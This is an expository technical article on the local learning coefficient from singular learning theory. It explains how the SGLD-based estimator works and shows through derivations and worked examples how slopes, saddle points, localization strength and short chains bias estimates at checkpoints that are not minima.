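# Estimating the local learning coefficient at points that are not minima

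## What is the local learning coefficient and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) measures how complex a trained neural network is near one particular setting of its parameters, usually the one that training arrived at. The more room there is to change the parameters slightly without making the network noticeably worse, the lower the coefficient and the simpler the network. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the local version of Watanabe's coefficient in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and proposed a way to estimate it in networks with millions of parameters.

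A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Collect them in a vector w with d entries. For an input x, the network with parameters w assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y. The training loss over n examples is

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

which is low when the network gives high probability to the correct outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the two losses most common in practice, both have this form. Training adjusts w step by step to bring Lₙ down. The population loss L(w) is the same average taken over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Nobody can compute it for real data, but the theory concerns L, and Lₙ has to stand in for it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, and w* denotes the checkpoint under study.

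### Complexity as a rate of shrinking

Suppose that w* is a minimum of the population loss, and draw a small closed ball around it in which no point has a lower loss than the centre. Now allow a small excess loss e and collect every parameter in the ball whose loss is within e of the minimum. The volume of this set is

V(e) = volume of { w in the ball : L(w) − L(w*) < e }.

If V(e) is large, a rough description of the parameters, which takes few bits, is enough to get a good network. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used this idea in 1997 to quantify the complexity of trained networks. But the number of bits depends on e, and no value of e is clearly the right one. The LLC avoids this choice by measuring how fast V(e) shrinks as e goes to zero.

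Two losses, each with two parameters, show the difference. The loss w1² + w2² is a round bowl. The points with loss below e form a disc of radius √e, so V(e) = πe. The exponent of e is 1, so λ = 1. The loss w1²·w2⁴ is zero along both coordinate axes, so its minima form a cross centered at the origin. Within the square where both parameters are between −1 and 1, the region with loss below e has area 8·e^(1/4) − 4·e^(1/2). The first term dominates for small e, so λ = 1/4. At e = 0.01, the disc has an area of 0.03, while the cross-shaped region has an area of 2.13, more than half of the square. At e = 0.0001, the disc's area is a hundred times smaller, but the cross-shaped region still has an area of 0.76.

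A regular model with d parameters behaves like the round bowl. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes of the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose d axes each have a length proportional to √e, so V(e) is proportional to e^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The steepness of the bowl changes only the constant factor in V(e), so the complexity is half the parameter count at every minimum.

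Neural networks are not regular. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, one can halve all the weights and biases going into a layer, double the weights coming out of it, and leave every output unchanged. Watanabe found the law that covers such cases:

V(e) ≈ c · e^λ · (−log e)^(m−1) as e goes to 0,

where λ is a rational number, m is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m = 1 the volume is simply proportional to e^λ. The loss w1²·w2² is the smallest example with m = 2: the same calculation on the square gives an area of 4·√e·(1 − ½·log e), so λ = 1/2 with an extra logarithm. In singular models, the ones that are not regular, λ is at most d/2 and often well below it. It also depends on the data, since the data shape the loss.

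Lau and colleagues show that, once the excess loss is small, λ is the number of additional bits needed to halve it. That number is one for the round bowl and a quarter for the cross.

λ is easy to find when the loss is a product of even powers of the parameters. Each parameter raised to the power 2k contributes a candidate 1/(2k), and λ is the smallest candidate. For w1²·w2⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. Watanabe's theory reduces every other case to this one using resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. The theorem guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the loss into such a product, and the candidates are then corrected for how the new coordinates stretch volume. Finding that change of coordinates is hard. Mathematicians have done it for a few model families, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*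 (2026) treats models with two parameters. There is no known way to calculate λ exactly for a network of practical size, so it has to be estimated.

Part of the LLC's appeal is that it does not change under a smooth, invertible change of parameters. Older measures of a minimum's flatness, based on second derivatives, change when the weights of a ReLU network are rescaled, even if the network still computes the same function. One limitation is that the LLC measures only how hard a solution is for a particular model to represent, so a solution with a low LLC may be complicated in other senses. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16 and the identity has 1/2, so the LLC ranks the lookup table as simpler.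 They suspect that real networks are less pathological.

### The conditions of the definition

This all assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss, meaning that some ball around it contains no point with lower loss. If w* is on a slope, every ball around it, however small, contains points with lower loss. V(e) then does not shrink to zero as e does, so the exponent is undefined.

The estimator relies on a link between the LLC and Bayesian statistics that holds only under further conditions. One is that no other point in the ball with the same loss has a smaller coefficient than w*. In the example w1²·w2⁴, the point (0, 1) has a coefficient of 1/2, and a ball around it must be small enough to exclude the origin, where the coefficient is 1/4. There are also technical conditions, for instance that the model depends analytically on its parameters and that the prior (the weight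 a Bayesian gives to each parameter before seeing data) is positive at w*.

The last condition, relative finite variance, has two parts. First, any two optimal parameters in the ball must give the same distribution over outputs. Second, the mean of r must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the mean of r², where r is the log ratio, on one example, of the probability under the best parameters to the probability under w. This means a parameter cannot have an average loss close to the optimum while its losses on individual examples differ widely from the optimal ones. The condition holds when the network can reproduce the process that generated the data, as when the labels come from another network of the same architecture. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

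### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody measures volumes in a million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues go by way of the local free energy, a quantity from Bayesian statistics:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) · φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over the ball and φ is the prior. The integral is large when the ball contains many parameters that fit the data well, so a low free energy means a high concentration of good solutions near w*.

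The volume law gives the value of this integral. Leave aside the prior and the difference between training and population loss, and take V(e) = c·e^λ. Summing exp(−n·e) over the volume at each level of excess loss gives c·Γ(λ+1)·n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, and minus the logarithm of that is λ·log n plus a constant. Put the loss at the minimum back in, and the result is

Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n.

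Watanabe's theorem establishes this for the training loss, with smaller terms that include −(m−1)·log log n. The formula describes a trade-off between fit and simplicity. If two solutions have equal loss, the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over parameters after seeing the data) favours the one with the lower LLC. *Patterning* (2026) uses this property to choose which solution a network learns. If the losses differ, which solution the posterior favours can depend on n. For example, if one solution has λ = 50 and a loss 0.01 higher than another with λ = 100, the posterior favours the first up to about 54,500 examples and the second beyond that.

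Rearranging the formula suggests the estimate λ ≈ (Fₙ − n·Lₙ(w*)) / log n. Lau and colleagues call this idealized because it is infeasible to compute the free energy or to confine a sampler to a small ball in high dimension. They replace both steps with feasible substitutes.

Instead of a ball with a hard edge, they use a Gaussian restoring term that penalizes distance from w*. This gives a probability distribution over parameters, the local posterior, proportional to

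exp( −t·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

Here γ is the localization strength, and t = nβ is the sampling scale, where n is the number of examples and β is an inverse temperature. At β = 1 the loss is weighted as in an ordinary Bayesian posterior. A smaller β flattens the distribution, so the samples spread further.

To avoid computing the free energy, they borrow a result that Watanabe published in 2013 under the name of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion. It replaces the free energy by an average that a sampler can deliver, the average of n·Lₙ(w) under the posterior at β = 1/log n. The volume law shows why this works. If the density is proportional to exp(−t·e) and the volume grows like e^λ, the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. Multiply by n and the average excess is λ/β, which at Watanabe's temperature is λ·log n, exactly the second term of the free energy.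 Substituting into the idealized formula gives the estimator:

λ̂ = t · ( average of Lₙ under the local posterior − Lₙ(w*) ).

The estimate is the average increase in loss when the parameters are perturbed around the checkpoint, multiplied by t. For a simple network, the loss increases only slightly. The reference loss is the loss that the formula subtracts, normally the loss at the checkpoint.

In the idealized calculation, any t would give the same answer. The temperature matters only because the training loss is a noisy copy of the population loss. At β = 1, the samples have an excess loss of about λ/n, which is no bigger than the random differences between the two losses. At β = 1/log n, the excess loss is log n times higher, a factor of about 14 for a million examples. The estimate is still noisy. In the expansion that Lau and colleagues give, the random error of λ̂ is of order √(λ/(2·log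 n)), so it falls very slowly as n grows. The error is small relative to λ when λ is large. For λ = 1000 and a million examples, it is about 6.

Lau and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. They can extend Watanabe's proofs to show that the sampled average matches the free energy of the Gaussian-localized problem in its two leading terms, with some coefficient in front of log n. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC "given certain conditions on γ", but they do not specify the conditions and leave the proof to future work. Their support for the conjecture is that their experiments agree with it. Some condition on γ is surely necessary. The Gaussian term adds only a finite penalty for distance from w*, and for a fixed γ this penalty stays the same while the weight of the loss grows with the amount of data. With enough data, a distant region of lower loss would outweigh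 the neighbourhood of w*, and the coefficient would then describe that region. In practice, samplers start at w* and stop long before they could travel so far, but the theory does not cover such short runs.

### The sampler

The average over the local posterior comes from a random walk. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each. For the local posterior, one step changes the parameters by

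Δw = −(ε/2) · [ t·∇Lₘ(w) + γ·(w − w*) ] + noise,

where Lₘ is the loss on a random batch of m examples, ∇Lₘ is its gradient, ε is the step size, and the noise has variance ε in every coordinate. The first term in the brackets pulls the walk towards lower loss, the second pulls it back to the checkpoint, and the noise pushes it outwards. The whole procedure is short:

1. Set w equal to the checkpoint w*.
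2. Draw a batch of m examples, compute the loss on it at the current w, and record that loss.
3. Update w with the step above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps, the chain length.
5. Average the recorded losses, leaving out an early stretch called the burn-in, during which the walk has not yet settled.
6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by t.

The gradient computation already produces the recorded loss, so an estimate takes about as much compute as the same number of training steps. Implementations differ in small ways, such as how they compute the reference loss. Lau and colleagues use the full dataset, while *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses the first batch.

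The sampling scale t sets how strongly the loss counts relative to the noise and the restoring force, and it also multiplies the final result. With Watanabe's temperature, t equals n/log n, about 72,000 for a million examples, but researchers often choose it directly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses 1000. The localization strength γ controls how far the walk can drift from the checkpoint. The step size ε sets how far the walk moves at a time, and the chain length sets how long it can explore. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy but makes each step take more compute. Averaging several independent chains reduces the randomness of the result, and the spread between them shows how large that randomness is. A poor choice of these settings can shift the estimate in either direction.

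No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the local posterior correctly. The known convergence results assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, or a similar condition. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks, the models on which researchers test the estimator. The loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, and earlier work had shown that the full-gradient version of the algorithm can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that, because of the Gaussian term, the method also falls outside Watanabe's theorem, which requires a bounded parameter space. They consider it unexplained that SGLD still gives good results, and they think the explanation depends on which region the chains effectively cover.

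### How well it works at minima

Without a theorem, the case for the estimator rests on experiments where the true coefficient is known. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, note that the first work on the method recovered the true coefficient only in toy models with two parameters, and that in networks of about 2 million parameters it showed only that repeated runs agreed with one another. Their own experiments, which Lau and colleagues also report, went much further.

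They used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a sequence of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps. Such a network computes a single matrix multiplication, but its loss landscape is highly singular because many sequences of matrices have the same product. The smallest case is y = w2·w1·x with the target function zero. Its loss is proportional to w1²·w2², which is the example above with the extra logarithm. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks that depends only on the layer widths and the rank of the matrix the network has to represent. No exact values are known for any more realistic kind of deep network. Surprisingly, the formula implies that λ tends to fall as the networks get deeper, even though the parameter count goes up.

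Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and, with probability one half, reduced a matrix to a random lower rank. Each network then produced the labels for random inputs, which made its parameters a global minimum of the loss. They ran SGLD with batches of 500 and γ = 1, and averaged over only the last 10% of each chain.

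| Parameters (approx.) | Hidden layers | Layer widths | Step size ε | SGLD steps | Examples n | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10 thousand | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100 thousand | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
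| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The estimates closely match Aoyagi's values across all six size classes. Some runs failed because the chain diverged numerically, since all networks in a size class shared one step size and it did not suit every network. The experimenters then repeated the test at points typical of real use. They trained each network for 50,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, and estimated the LLC where training ended. The estimates remained accurate, even though the sampler now used the same data the network was trained on.

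This is good evidence, but the experimenters point out a flaw. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC at any global minimum, while the tests used randomly chosen minima. The experimenters did not expect the two values to differ much but could not be certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the true LLC at those minima. If the true LLC at some tested network was higher than the formula's value, an estimate that matched the formula was too low.

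Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark for LLC estimation from newer mathematics by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, which gives the LLC at any chosen minimum of a deep linear network. They tested the most degenerate minima, where the LLC takes its global minimum value, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. For arbitrary minima, the exact calculation takes so much computation that they had to use networks of around 10,000 parameters or fewer. All five samplers they compared, including plain SGLD, could reach an average error of zero at some step size. SGLD's estimates were accurate at the arbitrary minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, and variants that adapt the step to each parameter gave estimates that were too high at the arbitrary minima. The estimator's bias thus depends on the geometry it is supposed to measure, which complicates comparisons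 between points whose geometry differs.

Deep linear networks may also be an easy test. Their learning coefficients always equal half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. In general this value is only an upper bound, so these networks do not show the full range of degeneracy that a model can have. The labels in the first set of experiments also had almost no noise, so the training loss had its minimum in the right place and relative finite variance held automatically.

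In a separate experiment, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA uses the gradient over the whole dataset and accepts or rejects each step to correct the error of taking finite steps, so in the long run it samples the intended distribution exactly. They ran both samplers on a small ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units, with γ = 1 and a step size of 10⁻⁵. They varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 examples and gave SGLD batches of only 32. The two estimates agreed at every size, and SGLD needed far less computation, especially on larger datasets. This result supports using small batches, but it doesn't test the conjecture about γ, because both samplers target the same Gaussian-localized distribution and would share any error in it.

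For nonlinear networks of practical size, there are no exact LLC values to compare estimates with, and Furman and Lau say that accuracy cannot be assessed there until mathematicians derive more of them. Consistency can still be checked. When they rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network against each other by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, the estimate stayed the same, as it should for the LLC, provided that they adjusted the sampler's step in each layer to match. Lau and colleagues trained a network of 1.9 million parameters on images of handwritten digits and found estimates of the order of 1000, about a thousandth of the d/2 of a regular model, with little variation between training runs. Nobody knows whether 1000 is the true value, and Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons in which the model and the sampler's settings stay fixed and one factor changes.

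### Why researchers want the number during training

Comparing estimates could also help researchers follow a network as it learns. The free-energy formula suggests that learning should move from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes estimates that jump at discrete moments as new internal structure forms, so they might detect changes that the loss curve may not reveal. This requires running the sampler at checkpoints from the middle of training, most of which are not minima of the loss.

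## What does the estimator return where the gradient is not zero?

At a checkpoint from mid-training, the estimator usually returns a number, just as it does at the end. That number cannot be an estimate of the LLC, because the LLC does not exist where the gradient is not zero.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which follows small transformers through training, acknowledges that its checkpoints typically violate the conditions in the definition of the local learning coefficient, and that one might expect the sampler to explore directions in which the loss falls. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also lists among its limitations that there is no clear way to tell whether a checkpoint is a local minimum of the population loss.

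### The definition on a slope

The simplest loss with a nonzero gradient is linear, L(w) = L(w*) + g·x, where x = w − w* is the displacement from the checkpoint w* and g is the gradient. Suppose there are two parameters, the gradient has length 0.1, and the ball is a disc of radius 1.

The points with loss below L(w*) + e fill the downhill half of the disc and a thin strip on the uphill side. Their area is about π/2 + 20e, which is 1.77 at e = 0.01 and 1.573 at e = 0.0001. As e goes to zero, the area tends to a positive constant, π/2, so it scales as e⁰ and the exponent is 0. The exponent is also 0 for any other network at any point where the gradient is not zero.

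One could try to repair the definition by counting only the points whose loss is within e of L(w*), above or below, but the exponent would then be 1 for any number of parameters. On the disc, these points form a strip with an area of about 40e. In a million dimensions, they form a thin slab around the surface of constant loss through w*, with thickness proportional to e. Curvature bends the slab but does not change the exponent.

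The same result follows algebraically from a rule in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* for functions that can take either sign. After a change of coordinates, a coordinate with power k contributes (s+1)/k, where s is its power in the factor by which the change stretches volume. Where the gradient is not zero, the loss difference can itself be one of the coordinates, with k = 1 and s = 0, so the exponent is 1 regardless of the number of parameters.

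Another fix is to measure the excess loss from the lowest point in the ball. On a slope, this point lies on the ball's edge, which can change the exponent. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) treats this effect. If the loss is linear, the points within e of the lowest loss form a cap of the ball, whose volume is proportional to e^((d+1)/2). For a cube with one face at right angles to the gradient, the exponent would be 1, so the result depends on the shape of the region chosen around the checkpoint.

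The free energy has the same problem. With one parameter, an interval of radius r around the checkpoint, a flat prior and a straight-line loss of slope g, the integral gives

Fₙ ≈ n·L(w*) − n·g·r + log(n·g).

The first two terms sum to n times the lowest loss in the interval, which occurs at the downhill end. The idealized estimate, (Fₙ − n·L(w*)) / log n, then contains the term −n·g·r / log n, which goes to minus infinity as n grows. For a million examples, g = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the estimate is about −723. Halving the radius roughly halves the estimate, whereas at a minimum every sufficiently small ball gives the same λ.

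*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves in general that the exponent depends only on the neighbourhood of the points where the excess loss is zero. A checkpoint where the gradient is not zero is never one of these points, so its surroundings do not affect the exponent.

### The estimate at equilibrium

The practical estimator has a restoring force in place of the ball, so it can return a finite number on a slope. Calculating that number requires two simplifications. One is to assume that the sampler has reached equilibrium, meaning that its samples follow the local posterior, although a chain of finite length may never get there. The other is to replace the loss near the checkpoint by its second-order approximation,

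L(w* + x) ≈ L(w*) + g·x + ½·xᵀHx,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The restoring force is equally strong in all directions, so one can turn the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of H. The problem then splits into d separate problems with one variable each. From here on, h and g stand for the curvature and the gradient component in a single direction.

In that direction, the local posterior is proportional to exp( −t·(gx + ½hx²) − ½γx² ). Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with

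- variance 1/(th + γ), and
- mean −tg/(th + γ), which lies downhill from the checkpoint.

The average change in loss is g times the mean, plus ½h times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. Multiplying by t and collecting terms gives two contributions to the estimate:

curvature term = ½ · th / (th + γ)

slope term = −t²g² · (th + 2γ) / ( 2·(th + γ)² )

The estimate is the sum of both terms over all directions. Cai (2026) derives the same result in matrix form in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, but writes the restoring force in terms of a radius whose inverse square is γ.

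At a minimum, the estimator would return only the curvature term. This term is close to ½ in a direction where th is much larger than γ, and zero in a flat direction. The sum of the curvature terms is therefore about half the number of directions in which the loss constrains the sampler more strongly than the restoring force does. At a minimum of a regular model, this includes all d directions once t is large, so the sum approaches d/2, the correct LLC.

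The slope term is never positive, because th + γ is positive whenever the Gaussian exists, and th + 2γ is then positive too. So, within the quadratic model, a gradient lowers the estimate below what the curvature alone would give. How far depends on which of two regimes a direction is in.

In a flat direction (h = 0), the slope term is −t²g²/γ. The sampler drifts downhill until the restoring force balances the slope, at a distance of tg/γ. The loss there is lower by tg²/γ, and the estimator multiplies this difference by t. Cai works out the case where the loss is linear in all directions, so the curvature term vanishes and the whole estimate is −t²‖g‖²/γ.

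**Curved directions.** If th is much larger than γ, the slope term is close to −t·g²/(2h). The loss in this direction is a parabola whose bottom lies g²/(2h) below the checkpoint, so the slope term is about −t times the checkpoint's height above the bottom. γ doesn't appear in this approximation because the restoring force is too weak to keep the sampler from the bottom. Changing γ therefore makes almost no difference as long as it stays much smaller than th.

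Because t is large, even a small height above the bottom can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a network's curvature terms add up to 1000 and t = 72,000, Watanabe's choice for a million examples. If the checkpoint's loss is only 0.014 above the bottom along its curved directions, the slope terms add up to about −1000 and the estimate is zero. The training loss of Cai's small image classifiers fell from 0.79 after one pass through the data to 0.016 after a hundred, so a checkpoint from the middle of training could easily have a gap of 0.014.

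Even at a true minimum w* of the population loss there is a small slope term, because the training loss has its own minimum slightly to one side. In a regular model that can reproduce the process behind the data, the squared training gradient at w* averages h/n in a direction of curvature h, so the slope term averages −t/(2n), or −β/2. At β = 1 this cancels the curvature term of ½, and the estimate averages zero even though w* is a minimum. At Watanabe's β = 1/log n, the slope term reduces the estimate by only about 7% for a million examples. The lower β thus protects the estimate from a gradient caused by sampling noise, but not from the far larger gradient of an unfinished training run.

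The slope term also removes two properties that make the LLC attractive. The first is that, in theory, the estimate does not depend on t. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) mentions that temperatures other than Watanabe's are often more convenient because the sampler behaves better. On a slope, however, doubling t doubles the slope term in steeply curved directions and quadruples it in flat ones, while a curvature term already close to ½ hardly changes. The second is that the LLC stays the same under a change of parameters. On a slope, measuring a parameter in units twice as large doubles its gradient, which quadruples the slope term in a flat direction at the same γ, even though the network has not changed.

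### An example with two directions

The following example, calculated by hand from the two formulas and not measured on a network, shows the effect of the restoring force. Let t = 100. One direction has curvature h = 1 and no gradient, and the other is flat with a gradient of 0.1. The curved direction alone is a regular one-parameter model at its minimum, so its LLC is 0.5.

| Localization strength γ | Curvature term | Slope term | Estimate |
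|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | −100 | −99.5 |
| 10 | 0.455 | −10 | −9.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | −0.1 | −0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | −0.01 | −0.005 |

No value of γ gives a positive number, let alone 0.5. At γ = 1 the restoring force is weak enough for the curvature term to be nearly right, but the sampler drifts 10 units down the flat direction. At γ = 10,000 the sampler drifts only 0.001 units, but the restoring force overwhelms the curvature that the estimator was supposed to detect.

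Someone who looked only at the last column could easily conclude that a stronger restoring force cures the problem, since the estimate climbs from −99.5 to almost zero. But the slope term is at least twice as large as the curvature term in every row. Both fall as 1/γ when γ is large. Adding up all directions in this limit gives

estimate ≈ ( ½·t·(sum of the curvatures) − t²·‖g‖² ) / γ,

which is Cai's formula for a tight restoring force. The sign depends on whether 2t·‖g‖² exceeds the sum of the curvatures, and γ has no say in it. A stronger restoring force hides the bias without removing it. Lau and colleagues give a related warning in their advice on using the estimator: if γ is too large, Lau and colleagues write, it can drown out the signal from the loss and destroy the sampler's sensitivity to the local geometry.

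The example gives an estimate near 0.5 only if γ is much smaller than th, to preserve the curvature term, and much larger than t²g², to suppress the slope term. Here th and t²g² both equal 100, so no γ meets both conditions. If the gradient in the flat direction were 0.001, t²g² would be 0.01, and γ = 1 would give 0.485. A small gradient in flat directions is therefore tolerable with a well-chosen γ. If the gradient lies along a curved direction, no γ works, because any γ weak enough to preserve that direction's curvature term also lets the sampler move to the bottom of the parabola.

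### Saddle points

A checkpoint with zero gradient can be a saddle point instead of a minimum. The loss then curves downward in at least one direction, so every ball around the checkpoint contains points with lower loss.

The volume definition fails here in much the same way as on a slope. The smallest example is the loss L(w*) + w1·w2 with the checkpoint at the origin. In the square where w1 and w2 are between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is below L(w*) + e tends to half the square's area as e shrinks, so the exponent is 0. The area where the loss is within e of L(w*) is 4e·(1 − log e), which follows the volume law with exponent 1 and multiplicity 2. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (2024) gives the same values for the product of two variables.

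For the estimate, let the curvature in the downward direction be −h, with h positive. The slope term is zero because there is no gradient, and the curvature term becomes

−th / ( 2·(γ − th) ).

The contribution of a downward direction is negative, and its size grows without limit as γ falls towards th. With t = 100 and h = 1, it is −0.06 at γ = 1,000, −0.5 at γ = 200, −5 at γ = 110 and −50 at γ = 101. An upward direction of the same curvature can never contribute more than +0.5, so one downward direction can outweigh many upward ones. If γ is very large, each contribution is roughly proportional to its curvature, so upward and downward contributions can cancel. The estimate at a saddle point can then be close to zero and look like that of a very simple network.

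When γ is below th, the quadratic model has no equilibrium. The downhill push grows faster with distance than the restoring force does, so the sampler accelerates away from the checkpoint and its estimate depends on when it stops. Cai notes more generally that a Gaussian restoring term does not turn every downward-curving quadratic into a valid probability distribution.

The threshold is low at common settings. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong. At t = 10,000, the value in Cai's experiments, γ = 10 fails to hold the sampler in directions where the downward curvature exceeds 0.001, and at γ = 1 the limit is 0.0001. A checkpoint could have many such directions and still pass a test for a small gradient.

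### Where the quadratic model breaks down

Cross-entropy on a classification task is never negative, whereas a quadratic function can decrease without bound. So exp(−t·loss) is never more than 1, and the local posterior exists for every positive γ, even at a saddle point where the quadratic model has no equilibrium. Cai likewise notes that the true distribution may exist where the quadratic one does not. But the equilibrium may then lie far from the checkpoint, where the checkpoint's gradient and curvature give no information about the loss.

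The same bound limits how negative an estimate can get. The average sampled loss cannot be below zero, so the estimate cannot be below −t·L(w*). In the example above, at γ = 1, the quadratic model predicts that the loss falls by 1.0 along the flat direction. If the loss at the checkpoint is 0.8, it cannot fall by that much, so the landscape must level off or turn upward before the sampler gets that far.

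Even where the gradient is small, the sampler can move too far from the checkpoint for a second-order approximation to hold. Samples spread over a distance of about 1/√γ in each flat direction. In a network with d = 10⁶ parameters, most of them flat, the total distance from the checkpoint is about √(d/γ), or 1000 at γ = 1. If the weights are typically around 0.1 in size, the parameter vector has a length of only 100, so at equilibrium the sampler would be ten times further from the checkpoint than the checkpoint is from zero. No second-order approximation holds over that range. Practical chains stop well before equilibrium, so the formulas describe them better in some directions than in others.

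The quadratic model also misses the singular structure that Lau and colleagues designed the LLC to measure. At the origin of w1²·w2⁴, all second derivatives are zero, so the curvature terms sum to 0, but the true coefficient is 1/4. The quadratic formulas explain how a gradient biases the estimate, but they cannot replace the estimator at a singular minimum.

The bias also appears in trained networks. Cai trained five small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran the sampler five times at every checkpoint with t = 10,000. After the first pass through the data, the standard estimate averaged −3161. Dividing by t shows that the sampled networks' loss was about 0.32 lower than the checkpoint's loss of 0.79, so the sampler had in effect continued training the network. The average estimate stayed negative through the eighth pass, then turned positive, reaching 253 after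 40 passes and 373 after 100.

The slope term shrinks as training approaches a minimum, and this alone would make the estimate rise, so the curve does not necessarily show a steady growth in complexity. Cai does not split the standard estimate into its two terms, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from each. The data also come from a single small architecture, and the proportions may be different in other networks.

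Lau and colleagues attribute negative estimates to checkpoints that are not near a local minimum, or to samplers that move into a region of lower loss. In their experiments with an image-recognition network, they removed negative and divergent runs by hand, and they report that these were too rare to change the curves. Discarding negative runs is a reasonable way to catch the worst failures, but a positive estimate can also contain a slope term. An estimate of 200 could come from curvature terms that add up to 200 at a minimum, or from curvature terms of 1000 and slope terms of −800 at a point where the gradient is not zero.

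## How do step size, localization strength and chain length change the estimate?

The equilibrium formulas assume an infinitely long chain. In practice, chains start at the checkpoint and run for a few thousand steps, and most directions in a large network are so flat that the sampler cannot reach equilibrium along them in that time. The estimate then depends on the step size ε and the number of steps k as much as on the localization strength γ.

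### A chain that stops early

Take a flat direction with gradient g, and let x be the displacement from the checkpoint. Averaged over the noise and the random batches, one SGLD step changes x by −(ε/2)·(tg + γx). Starting from x = 0, the mean displacement after k steps is

−(tg/γ) · (1 − (1 − εγ/2)^k).

The loss is linear in x, so multiplying by g gives the average change in loss, and multiplying by t gives the estimate at step k:

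λ̂ₖ = −(t²g²/γ) · (1 − (1 − εγ/2)^k).

For very large k, this approaches the equilibrium slope term, −t²g²/γ, over about 2/(εγ) steps. After far fewer steps, it is close to −t²g²εk/2, which doesn't contain γ because the sampler has not yet moved far enough for the restoring force to matter. Only the product εk then determines how far the sampler drifts. In a flat direction, a chain of k steps drifts as far as an equilibrated chain with γ = 2/(εk) would.

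In a curved direction the loss pulls the sampler back, so th replaces γ and the sampler settles in about 2/(εth) steps, long before it settles in flat directions.

The settings Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18, an image classifier, show how far a short chain's estimate can be from its equilibrium value. They estimated the LLC throughout training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so Watanabe's temperature gives t ≈ 4,600. In several of these experiments, they set ε to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ to 1, ran the chain for 3,000 steps and kept the last 10%. A flat direction would need about 10 million steps to reach equilibrium. A direction of curvature h needs about 2,200/h steps, so 3,000 steps are roughly enough where h is at least 1 but too few where h is smaller. In flat directions, the sampler drifts about as far as it would at equilibrium with γ ≈ 3,500. If the loss were exactly linear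 with a squared gradient length of 0.01, the estimate would be about −61, compared with −214,000 at equilibrium.

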